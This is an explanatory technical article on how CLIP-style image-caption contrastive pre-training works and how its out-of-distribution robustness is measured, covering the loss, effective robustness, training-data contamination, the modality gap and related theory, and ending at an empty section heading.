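# Out-of-distribution limits of image-caption pre-training and their effect on downstream vision models

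## How image-caption pre-training works and how robustness is measured

Image-caption pre-training trains computer vision models on pictures from the web paired with the text published beside them. It produces two neural networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million image-caption pairs. Other groups have since used the same method on public data, and researchers now call those models CLIP too.

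Engineers usually use the pre-trained image encoder for more than matching pictures with captions. They build classifiers, object detectors, image generators, and chat systems that accept pictures on top of it. If the encoder handles some unfamiliar kind of image badly, these products can inherit the fault, even if their makers never looked at the pre-training data. Researchers dispute how serious this problem is. CLIP scored very well on tests designed to be unlike a model's training data, but the test designers had much smaller training sets in mind, and CLIP's 400 million web images may well include plenty that resemble the test images.

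### Two encoders and one loss

At the start of training, the outputs of the two encoders are unrelated. Training moves each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measures how close two embeddings are. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP rescales every embedding to length one, so the cosine equals the dot product.

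The work goes in batches. A batch of N pairs gives N × N possible pairings of an image with a caption, of which N are right. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image i and caption j. The contrastive loss is then

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand term treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the N captions as answers. The right-hand term does the same for each caption, with the N images as answers, so the loss is called symmetric. The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. Radford and colleagues (2021) trained τ along with the encoders in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP.

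A batch of three pairs shows the arithmetic. Suppose it holds a photograph of a dog, a photograph of a cat and a pencil drawing of a dog, and suppose half-trained encoders give these (invented) similarities, with each image's own caption in bold:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a cat asleep" | "pencil study of a dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | **0.30** | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Photograph of a cat | 0.10 | **0.30** | 0.00 |
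| Pencil drawing of a dog | 0.30 | 0.10 | **0.20** |

Dividing the top row by τ = 0.1 gives 3, 1 and 2, with exponentials of 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4. The correct caption's probability is 20.1/30.2 = 0.665, so the loss for that image is −ln 0.665 = 0.41. The cat's caption gets a probability of 0.844, for a loss of 0.17. The drawing's caption gets only 0.245, for a loss of 1.41, because the drawing is more similar to "a dog on a beach". The mean of these three losses is 0.66. Down the columns, the correct images get probabilities of 0.468, 0.787 and 0.468, with losses of 0.76, 0.24 and 0.76 and a mean of 0.59. The loss for the batch is the average of the two means, about 0.62. Encoders that gave every pairing the same similarity would have a loss of ln 3, or 1.10.

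Most of the image-side loss comes from the drawing, so the next update mainly moves the drawing's embedding towards "pencil study of a dog" and away from "a dog on a beach", even though the second caption is half right. The formula gives no credit for a partial match. It also contains no classes or styles, so the encoder learns about dogs or pencil drawings only when the captions in some batch make those distinctions useful for reducing the loss. A lower temperature makes the losses more uneven. At τ = 0.01, the same table would give the drawing a loss of 10 and the cat a loss of almost zero.

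In its announcement of CLIP, OpenAI describes the training task as picking the right text for an image out of 32,768 randomly sampled snippets. A batch of that size has about a billion wrong image-text pairings. Radford and colleagues went through the 400 million training pairs 32 times, for a total of 12.8 billion images, counting repeats.

### From class names to classifiers

The trained encoders can classify pictures without any labelled examples. To sort dogs from cats, one embeds the phrases "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", embeds the picture, and picks the phrase with the higher cosine similarity. This is a zero-shot classifier. In symbols, with f for the image encoder, g for the text encoder and $t_c$ for the phrase that names class c, the prediction for an image x is

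$$\hat{c}(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \cos\big(f(x),\,g(t_c)\big)$$

The class phrases serve the same purpose as the learned weights in an ordinary linear classifier, so a user can change the task by changing a list of words. But OpenAI reports that accuracy can depend on the exact wording, and that the choice of classes matters too. When its testers offered demographic labels together with a few offensive ones such as "criminal", the model put about 32.3% of pictures of people aged 20 or under into the offensive categories. Adding the class "child" reduced that to 8.7%, although the image embeddings were unchanged.

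When labelled examples are available, people usually use them. One way is to train a linear probe, which leaves the encoder frozen and fits a linear classifier, typically logistic regression, to its embeddings. With linear probes, the best CLIP model beat the best public model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on 20 of the 26 datasets in OpenAI's comparison. Another way is full fine-tuning, which also updates the encoder's weights. If the encoder gives two classes the same embeddings, a linear probe can't separate them, because the embeddings are its only input. Full fine-tuning can fix this by moving the embeddings apart, but it may also move others that were fine.

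The encoder can also be part of a larger system. As Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, CLIP is the backbone of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. In many multimodal language models, an encoder of this type converts a picture into vectors, and the language model receives these vectors instead of the pixels.

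### Caption mismatch and embedding alignment

The word "misalignment" has two easily confused uses in this literature. One refers to a problem in the data called caption mismatch, where a web caption doesn't describe its image. The caption may instead be a file name, a joke, or an advertisement for something else on the page. A person can identify a mismatch by comparing the caption with the image, without using a model.

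Embedding alignment is the cosine similarity between a trained model's embedding of an image and its embedding of the image's correct class name. It depends on both the image and the model, so the same photograph may have high alignment in one CLIP model and low alignment in another. AlignmentScore, which researchers have tested as a predictor of accuracy after fine-tuning, is based on this similarity.

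Mismatched captions can plausibly lower the alignment between images and text, but so can a lack of training examples. A model trained on accurate captions may still assign a low similarity between an image and its correct name if it never saw that kind of image in training. Low alignment does not always cause an error, because a zero-shot classifier picks the class name most similar to the image. If the right name has a similarity of 0.20 and every wrong name has 0.10, the classifier is still correct.

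Caption quality is hard to measure. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. The name of the image's class appeared somewhere in the title, description or tags for 94% of them, but in the title alone for only 52%. One picture of a drake, for example, is accurately titled "Reflected Duck", but a search for "drake" in the title finds nothing. Counting class names in captions therefore overstates mismatch. It can also miss the opposite problem, where an accurate caption omits what a later test will measure. Radford and colleagues found this with Country211, a test of guessing where someone took a photograph. CLIP's training data contained many of the test's images, but the accompanying text often did not mention the place.

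### The test sets and the training sets

Most of the evidence on CLIP's robustness comes from a small family of test sets, nearly all of them built around ImageNet.

- **ImageNet** has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, mostly photographs, and a test set from the same source that serves as the standard measure of accuracy.
- **ImageNet-V2** is a later reproduction of the ImageNet test set, with slight differences in how crowdworkers selected the images.
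- **ImageNet-Sketch** consists of black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes.
- **ImageNet-R** collects art, patterns and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- **ImageNet-A** consists of unmodified images that its makers kept only if ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, got them wrong.
- **ObjectNet** shows everyday objects against random backgrounds, at odd rotations and from odd viewpoints; 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.
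- **DomainNet** covers the same classes in six styles: photographs, paintings, clip art, sketches, infographics and very quick line drawings.
- **DomainBed**, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, is a suite of datasets with several domains each, on which a model trains on some domains and faces another at test time.

OpenAI did not publish its 400 million pairs, so anyone who wants to search or alter a training set has to use a public one. LAION-400M has about 400 million image-text pairs from the web, and no person has sorted the images by style. It shrinks as links break, and Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues could download only 377 million pairs. CC12M (Conceptual 12M) has about 12 million web images with captions. YFCC-15M has 15 million pairs from a collection of 100 million Flickr items. Radford and colleagues created it in the original CLIP work by keeping the items with usable English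 text. OpenAI's own training set also includes a filtered part of the same Flickr collection.

### Unlike which data?

Researchers call a test image out-of-distribution when it is unlike the training data. For a model that is pre-trained and then fine-tuned, the term is ambiguous unless it specifies which training data. Suppose someone fine-tunes a classifier on photographs of dogs and then tests it on drawings of dogs. The drawings are out-of-distribution with respect to the fine-tuning data, but the pre-training data may have included thousands of similar drawings.

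MNIST, an old collection of handwritten digits, is the reverse case. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's pre-training data and found almost nothing that looked like MNIST's images. Zero-shot CLIP reached 88% accuracy on them, worse than logistic regression on the raw pixels, while humans reach 99.75%. If CLIP were fine-tuned on MNIST's training set, the test set would be in distribution for the fine-tuning data but still out of distribution for the pre-training data. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP does little to fix brittle generalisation in deep learning and is mostly an attempt to get round it by training on so much data that everything counts as familiar, a hope they call naive.

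The ImageNet family of tests has the same ambiguity. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R were designed to differ from ImageNet, not from LAION-400M. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) gives separate names to two forms of overlap between a training set and a test set.

Sample contamination means that the training data contain copies or near-copies of particular test images. In 2021, Radford and colleagues checked 35 datasets for this with a duplicate detector and found a median overlap of 2.2% and a mean of 3.2%. They then compared accuracy on each full test set with accuracy on the part without duplicates. The overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest gain was 0.6 points, on a bird dataset with 12.1% overlap. They noted that they could not verify how many duplicates the detector missed among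 400 million images, and that the duplicated images may differ in difficulty from the rest, which could hide an effect. LAION-400M appears to have a similar level of overlap. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

Domain contamination means that the training data contain images in the style of the test set, whether or not any test image appears among them. For example, pencil drawings of horses in the training data contaminate a test set of pencil drawings, even if the test set has no horses and a duplicate detector finds no matches. To measure domain contamination, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues distinguished styles by texture. Natural images keep fine-grained texture, while renditions such as sketches, paintings and cartoons have flat or simplified texture.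 They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, then trained classifiers to label the rest of a deduplicated version of LAION with 200 million images.

| Share of renditions | Strict threshold (lower bound) | Default threshold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplicated LAION | 7.90% | 13.86% |
| ImageNet training set | 0.40% | 1.18% |

LAION contains at least about 16 million renditions, more than ten times the number of images of any kind in ImageNet's training set. Models trained on LAION therefore see drawings routinely, while models trained on ImageNet rarely do. The boundary between renditions and other images is not sharp, and the strict threshold leaves nearly two thirds of LAION ambiguous, but a difference this large does not depend on the exact boundary. The same classifiers also showed that in several test sets, including ImageNet-R and the photograph,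 clip art and painting parts of DomainNet, at least 5% of the images belong to the opposite domain.

### Effective robustness

Accuracy on a shifted test set is a poor measure of robustness by itself, because models that do better on the standard test tend to do better on shifted ones too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B is more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the two tests, compared with 5 for model A.

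Their remedy was to work out what shifted accuracy one should expect from a model of a given standard accuracy. They plotted 78 ordinary ImageNet models, with standard accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other, and found that the points fall close to a straight line once both axes use the logit scale, where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). For ImageNet-V2 the fit was nearly perfect, with an r² of 1.00 to two decimals, and for ObjectNet it was 0.95. The line gives a baseline β, and effective robustness ρ is the height of a model above it:

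$$\beta(x)=\mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(w\cdot\mathrm{logit}(x)+b\big),\qquad \rho=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}})$$

Suppose the fitted line has w = 1 and b = −0.6. It predicts a shifted accuracy of 68.7% for a model at 80% and 83.2% for a model at 90%. Model A then has an effective robustness of +6.3 points, and model B has −7.2 points.

A high ρ does not by itself make a model useful, since a technique can raise it while lowering accuracy on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is a model's shifted accuracy minus that of the same model without the technique. For example, adversarial training trains a model to resist tiny malicious changes to the pixels. On one test of consistency between neighbouring video frames, it gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 models that used it had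 8.5 points less shifted accuracy on average than without it.

ImageNet-A needs separate handling because it contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassifies. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while stronger ones improve steeply, so no single line fits all the models.

Before CLIP, almost nothing moved a model off the line that predicts accuracy on shifted data from accuracy on the standard test set. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models, 86 of which used a technique meant to improve robustness, and found that most of these techniques did not help on natural shifts. Training on much more data sometimes did. On dataset shifts such as ImageNet-V2, the notable gains they list for accurate models range from 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points, but one model trained on 300 million images had a slightly negative gain.

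### The 2021 claim

Against that background CLIP's numbers were startling. OpenAI's *CLIP* sets a zero-shot CLIP model beside ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet classifier with exactly the same accuracy on ImageNet:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
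| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

Because the two models have equal standard accuracy, the last column is roughly CLIP's effective robustness, provided that ResNet-101 lies near the line. This estimate is most reliable for ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, which cover all the ImageNet classes. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A have only 200 classes and ObjectNet shares 113 with ImageNet, and models with equal accuracy on all thousand classes may differ on a subset. The bottom row overstates CLIP's robustness most, because ImageNet-A was built from images that a close relative of ResNet-101 misclassified. Even so, the 35-point difference on sketches is much larger than any effect in the 2020 testbed. OpenAI reported that CLIP closed the "robustness gap", the loss of accuracy between the standard test and the shifted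 ones, by up to 75%.

Radford and colleagues also fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's embeddings using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet and 5.8 on ImageNet-V2, but fell by 4.7 on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. Most of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared. They concluded that effective robustness comes from keeping a model away from data specific to one distribution. In its announcement, OpenAI compared ordinary ImageNet models to a student who studies only from past exam papers. The comparison is fair for ImageNet, but it leaves out the possibility that CLIP's pre-training data included images very similar to those in ImageNet-Sketch.

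Basing the baseline on ImageNet accuracy can also skew the comparison, because ResNet-101 was trained on ImageNet and CLIP was not. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, tested how much this matters with 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust when the standard test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the standard test was drawn from YFCC. Models score lower on a standard test that differs from their training data, so the baseline predicts a lower score for them on the shifted test, and they appear robust because they exceed that prediction.

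Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both standard tests together. The line becomes a plane:

$$\beta(x,y)=\mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b\big)$$

In a smaller experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, this cut the apparent advantage of ImageNet models on one shifted test from 3.91 points to 0.56. The gains of CLIP-type models shrink as well. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for CLIP's effective robustness, though it does not change the raw accuracies in the table. The method also assumes that the two training sets are closer to each other than to the shifted test. That seems reasonable for ImageNet-V2, but it is doubtful for ImageNet-Sketch and a model trained on LAION, which contains at least 16 million renditions.

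Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness mainly to the training distribution, with little or no contribution from the captions or the loss. A diverse distribution could help in more than one way. The encoder might learn what a dog looks like from varied photographs, well enough to recognise one drawn in pencil, or it may have trained on many pencil drawings of dogs. The 2021 scores are compatible with both explanations.

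## What the contrastive objective teaches, in theory

The ideal solution to the contrastive loss has an exact formula, which gives the similarities that a perfect pair of encoders would produce. This helps separate what the training task teaches from what the network adds. For a pencil drawing of a dog, the ideal similarities depend on whether the training data include such drawings and how their captions describe them.

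### The ideal similarity

Write $h(x,y)=s(x,y)/\tau$ for the cosine similarity between image x and caption y, divided by the temperature. As the batch grows, the sums in the loss turn into averages over p, the distribution from which the training pairs come. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, write the loss in this limit as

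$$L(h)=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\left[-\ln\frac{e^{h(x,y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p(y')}\,e^{h(x,y')}}-\ln\frac{e^{h(x,y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p(x')}\,e^{h(x',y)}}\right]$$

They leave out a constant, ln N, so encoders that give every pairing the same similarity now have a loss of zero.

Take the left-hand term. For each image, the similarities imply a probability for every caption:

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{h(x,y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p(y')}\,e^{h(x,y')}}$$

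The fraction inside the logarithm is then q(y|x)/p(y). The term splits into a part that the encoders cannot change and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(y|x) and q(y|x), a measure of how far the implied probabilities are from the true ones. The divergence is zero only when they agree. Setting q equal to p and solving for h gives

$$h(x,y)=\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}+a(x)$$

Here a(x) can be any number, because raising all of an image's similarities by the same amount leaves the implied probabilities unchanged. The right-hand term has the same form with images and captions exchanged, so its minimum lies at ln(p(x|y)/p(x)) + b(y). Both ratios equal p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)). The two terms can therefore reach their minimum together only if a(x) = b(y) for every pair, which makes both of them a single constant:

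$$\frac{s(x,y)}{\tau}=\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+\text{constant}$$

The ratio inside the logarithm is how often an image and a caption occur together, divided by how often they would if all the captions were shuffled. Suppose "a dog on a beach" accompanies one image in 10,000 overall, but one in 200 images similar to a given photograph. The ratio is 50, so the ideal scaled similarity is ln 50, or about 3.9, higher than for a caption unrelated to the photograph, whose ratio is 1.

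This result builds on 2018 work on an earlier contrastive loss, and newer papers have extended it. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2025), in *A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning*, describe training as a reweighting of randomly shuffled pairs. The encoders determine the weights, and training adjusts them so that the probabilities of captions given images, and of images given captions, match the data. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) applies the ratio interpretation to both CLIP and SigLIP, a variant that replaces the softmax in CLIP's loss with a sigmoid.

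### What the loss leaves open

The theory treats the training pairs as a sample from a distribution p, and each image x affects the loss in proportion to p(x). If p(x) is zero, moving the image's embedding does not change the loss, so two models that both reach the minimum loss may put it in entirely different places. This problem arises with kinds of images that p lacks altogether. An ordinary holiday snapshot is still a draw from p, even though the training set almost certainly does not contain that exact file.

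Rare images pose a milder version of the same problem. If a domain makes up a share ε of the training images, and the implied caption probabilities for those images are off by a divergence of D, the left-hand term rises by only εD. A large error on one image in 100,000 therefore raises the term as little as a tiny error on every image.

In this formula, the ideal similarity depends on the image only through p(y|x). If two images have the same probability of receiving each possible caption, their ideal similarities to every caption are the same, and an encoder loses nothing by giving them the same embedding. It can therefore discard any detail that captions leave out, such as where someone took a photograph, unless the detail helps to predict something that captions do mention. An encoder may still keep such a detail by accident, since the network has to compute many intermediate features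 anyway.

### A worked example with dogs, cats and sketches

Suppose dogs and cats are equally common in a training set, both in photographs and in sketches. Captions of photographs name the right animal 96% of the time and the wrong one 4%. Captions of sketches say "a sketch" 80% of the time, name the right animal 12% of the time and the wrong one 8%. Suppose also that one image in ten is a sketch. Overall, "a dog" and "a cat" then each make up 46% of captions, and "a sketch" makes up 8%. These figures are invented, but they give exact ideal similarities, leaving out the constant:

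| | "a dog" | "a cat" | "a sketch" | Right animal minus wrong animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 0.74 | −2.44 | −∞ | 3.18 |
| Sketch of a dog | −1.34 | −1.75 | 2.30 | 0.41 |

The last column is ln(0.96/0.04) = ln 24 for the photograph and ln(0.12/0.08) = ln 1.5 for the sketch. It doesn't depend on the share of sketches, because "a dog" and "a cat" are equally common overall and their frequencies cancel.

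A zero-shot classifier choosing between "a dog" and "a cat" gets both images right if the similarities are ideal, but it has much less room for error on the sketch. If each scaled similarity can be off by up to Δ, the classifier can choose the wrong animal once 2Δ exceeds the margin. This happens when Δ exceeds 1.59 for the photograph but only 0.20 for the sketch. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives CLIP's final temperature as 1/100, so the margins in cosine similarity are only 0.032 for the photograph and 0.004 for the sketch.

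The ideal margin for sketches is small because the captions that name an animal are often wrong. The 80% of captions that say only "a sketch" do not shrink it. If the other 20% were as reliable as the photograph captions, with 19.2% of all sketch captions naming the right animal and 0.8% the wrong one, the margin would again be ln 24.

Uninformative captions also weaken the training signal for learning the distinction. If otherwise ideal encoders give dog sketches and cat sketches the same embedding, the loss rises by 0.0040 per sketch. The same failure on photographs adds 0.525 per photograph, about 130 times as much. Photographs are also nine times as common, so their total contribution is more than a thousand times larger. With the more reliable sketch captions, the penalty per sketch would be 0.105. All real training stops short of the minimum, so it could easily leave dog and cat sketches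 mixed up while separating the photographs almost perfectly.

### What real encoders add

The ideal solution allows any similarity for any pair, but real encoders must compute each similarity from two vectors of limited length. The cosine's bounded range is a minor restriction, because at τ = 0.01 scaled similarities run from −100 to 100. That range easily fits a margin of 3.18, and a strongly negative value can approximate the −∞ in the table.

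The number of dimensions matters more. If embeddings have d numbers, the model's scores for all possible image-caption pairs form a table, with a row for each image and a column for each caption, in which every entry is a dot product of two vectors of length d. The table therefore has rank at most d, however complicated the true relations are. For Gaussian data, Baptista and colleagues show that finding the embedding space becomes a low-rank matrix approximation problem. Such an approximation keeps the strongest links between the two kinds of data and drops the weakest. If image encoders behave similarly, a distinction worth 0.0040 per sketch would be among the first lost.

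Uesaka and colleagues object to representing each input by a single point. "A photo of dogs" fits a much larger range of images than "a photo of poodles", and it is hard to express both the breadth and the overlap with one vector per caption. They replace each vector with a weighted set of points, which can represent a richer class of similarities. They also show that if the scaled similarity is within Δ of the ideal for every image and caption of the kind seen in training, the classification loss of a linear classifier built from caption embeddings changes by at most 2Δ.

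How a network embeds an image outside its training distribution depends on how it extends what it learned, which varies between networks. In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) trained several image encoders with the same contrastive protocol on CC12M. Two were versions of the Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, and they encoded each patch's position differently. Both used the same type of text encoder and averaged 27.3% accuracy over 28 zero-shot classification datasets. But on five shifted variants of ImageNet, one averaged 27.2% and the other 33.2%, and on ImageNet-Sketch they scored 21.7% and 27.4% respectively. The loss and the caption data cannot explain the gap, because both were the same. However, all the image encoders started from ImageNet-trained weights, so some of the difference may predate the contrastive training.

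### Information imbalance and the modality gap

A caption usually contains much less information than its image. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) call this information imbalance in *Two Effects, One Trigger*. When the image encoder processes a picture of a small blue car on a wet street, it has no information about whether the caption mentions the colour, the size or the weather. It does best by emphasising what captions of such pictures usually mention, which tends to be the main object, and giving less weight to the rest.

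They tested this on synthetic images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes. They ran training five times, each time with a different factor mentioned in every caption, and the model always became biased towards that factor. Overall word frequency explained the bias poorly. Attribute words are more common than object words in the captions of LAION-2B, a larger relative of LAION-400M, yet most of the models that Schrodi and colleagues evaluated favour objects. This agrees with the ideal solution, which divides a caption's probability given the image by its overall frequency.

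Information imbalance may also explain why CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions, even though one would expect a photograph of a dog to end up close to the phrase "a photo of a dog". Liang and colleagues found this separation in 2022 and named it the modality gap. For 5,000 image-caption pairs, the centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart, with all embeddings lying on a sphere of radius 1.

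Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the start of training. An untrained deep network maps its inputs into a narrow cone, so any two outputs point in nearly the same direction. In a randomly initialised ResNet, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights produce different cones, and they argued that the contrastive loss then keeps the cones apart.

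Schrodi and colleagues found evidence against this account. A gap appeared even when they started training without one, and training closed a large initial gap when synthetic captions mentioned every attribute of the image. They also trained three CLIP models on CC12M, one with full captions, one with half of each caption removed, and one with three quarters removed, and found that fuller captions gave a smaller gap. They argue that incomplete captions limit how close an image can get to its own caption, so training reduces the loss further by pushing mismatched pairs apart, which drives all the images away from all the texts.

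Other researchers disagree about the cause. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remained even in an idealised set-up designed to remove the known causes, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. But in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) prove that if encoders can place their embeddings freely, the gap vanishes at the minimum of the loss, where each image's embedding coincides with its caption's. Narrow cones alone do not prevent this. They attribute the gap instead to dimension collapse, in which the embeddings of each type use only part of the available space. If images and texts collapse onto two different hyperplanes, the gap shrinks only to the smallest angle between the planes, and matching pairs cannot all align perfectly.

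These proofs give every pair its own freely chosen position, so they do not cover a vague caption that fits thousands of pictures, which is the case Schrodi and colleagues based their explanation on. The two accounts may be compatible, since captions that omit most visual attributes could plausibly cause text embeddings to use fewer dimensions, but the proofs do not establish this link. In July 2026, *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* still described the gap as common and pronounced in CLIP-type models.

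For classification, the gap is less harmful than it looks. If every class name's embedding has the same offset δ, it adds the same amount, x·δ, to every class's dot product with an image embedding x, so the top-scoring class stays the same. Real offsets are not perfectly uniform, and Liang and colleagues improved some zero-shot results by changing the size of the gap, sometimes by widening it. Across 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found that models with larger gaps performed slightly better, but the relation reversed once they controlled for factors such as model size. The gap does make raw cosine similarities hard to interpret, because a low value can reflect the general distance between images and texts instead of a problem with a particular image.

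### Why rich captions can make a model robust

If poor captions cause some of these problems, richer ones ought to help. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, prove that they can, in a simplified model. An image is a list of features, such as an animal and a background, and a caption is a possibly incomplete copy of the list. Both encoders are linear, and the loss uses plain differences between similarities instead of logarithms. The trained similarity between an image with features u and a caption with features v is then approximately

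$$\sum_i\sum_j C_{ij}\,u_i\,v_j$$

where $C_{ij}$ measures how strongly image feature i and caption feature j go together in the training data.

Their first setting has two classes, say cows and camels, and two backgrounds, grass and sand. In training, cows almost always appear on grass and camels on sand, but in testing the background is random. The animals vary a lot in appearance while the backgrounds hardly vary, and the captions describe all of this variation. Supervised training on class labels favours the background because it is the more stable cue. The resulting model's test accuracy is at most two thirds overall, and at most one third on images with the misleading background.

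Contrastive training also compares each cow image with the captions of other cows, so the model benefits from learning how cows differ. When the variance of the animal feature is set to 1, the model gives the animal about twice the weight of the background. Its accuracy is at least 81% overall, close to the best possible 85%, and 69% on images with a misleading background. If the captions identify the animal only as a "cow", without describing it further, the two weights become equal and accuracy on the misleading images falls to 50%, no better than chance. Describing the grass in more detail has almost no effect.

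The other setting has many classes, each with a defining feature and a misleading one that always accompanies it in training. In Xue and colleagues' example, the class is "tree" and the misleading feature is green leaves. Pictures of wolves or ski resorts may show bare trees in the background, and if their captions mention the trees, the model can learn that trees need not be green. A supervised classifier receives only the label "wolf", which carries no information about the trees.

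The theorem guarantees 100% accuracy here, but only under demanding conditions. Let α be the strength of the misleading feature relative to the defining one, and β the strength of a feature in other classes' images relative to its strength in its own class. With α = 10 and β = 1/3, supervised training reaches at most 60% accuracy. At the same values, the guarantee for contrastive training requires roughly 3,600 classes and captions that mention every feature. With twice as many classes, captions need to mention each secondary feature only about half the time. Below the threshold, accuracy is at most 50%.

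Xue and colleagues also trained models on real captions. Replacing the captions with class labels reduced robustness, and so did removing comparisons within a class from the loss. But the main comparison used small networks on top of frozen pre-trained encoders, and the contrastive models were only about as accurate as the supervised ones on shifted images because their standard accuracy was lower. These results modestly support the claim that the loss and the captions matter, contrary to Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the training distribution explains nearly all of the robustness. The theory covers only zero-shot classifiers. Fitting a new classifier to labels brings back the weakness of supervised training, which is consistent with the drop in robustness that Radford and colleagues observed when they fitted one to ImageNet labels.

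### Which theorems cover unfamiliar images

"Distribution shift" covers several different changes in these papers, and few of them involve an unfamiliar kind of image.

| Result | What changes at test time | Is the kind of image new? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification bound of Uesaka and colleagues | Class labels replace captions | No |
| Cows and camels in Xue and colleagues | Rare combinations become common | No |
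| Green trees in Xue and colleagues | A class appears without its usual companion feature | Only the combination is new |
| Gap theorems of Yi and colleagues | Nothing; they describe the training pairs | No |

The example with trees is the closest to the case of sketches. It shows that a model can handle a combination absent from its training data, such as a known class in a known style, if it has learned from other classes that the two features vary independently. This works only if the style appears somewhere in the training data and the captions mention it often enough. The example therefore supports compositional generalisation, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will handle a domain missing from pre-training.

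Xue and colleagues' formula implies that the model ignores a completely new feature. If no training image contains pencil strokes, for example, all the entries of C for that feature are zero, so the strokes don't affect the classification. The model classifies the drawing by whatever familiar features remain, perhaps the outline of the dog, but can't use fur or colour. This isn't guaranteed in a deep network, where an unfamiliar texture can change how every later layer processes the outline.

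Theory from 2026 has moved further towards variation in text. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Text as Partial Constraint*, consider several captions of one image and split each caption's embedding into a shared core and a remainder. Let a be the image's similarity to the core, b its sensitivity to the remainder, and ρ the largest allowed size of the remainder. The lowest similarity that any allowed caption can have with the image is

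$$a\sqrt{1-\rho^2}-\rho\,b$$

With a = 0.30, b = 0.20 and ρ = 0.30, this is 0.226, so changing only the wording could reduce the similarity by a quarter. The image stays fixed, so the theorem does not apply to new domains.

Yu and colleagues also prove that averaging K captions reduces the noise in the training target roughly in proportion to 1/√K. The proof assumes that the captions' deviations from the true core average to zero, which may not hold for sketches. If nearly everyone who posts a sketch of a dog writes only "a sketch", collecting more such captions gives a more precise estimate of the wrong target, one that omits the animal. Captions that name the animal would fix this, provided that the training data include sketches. Experiments that remove sketches from the data test what happens without them.

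## Retraining CLIP on altered data

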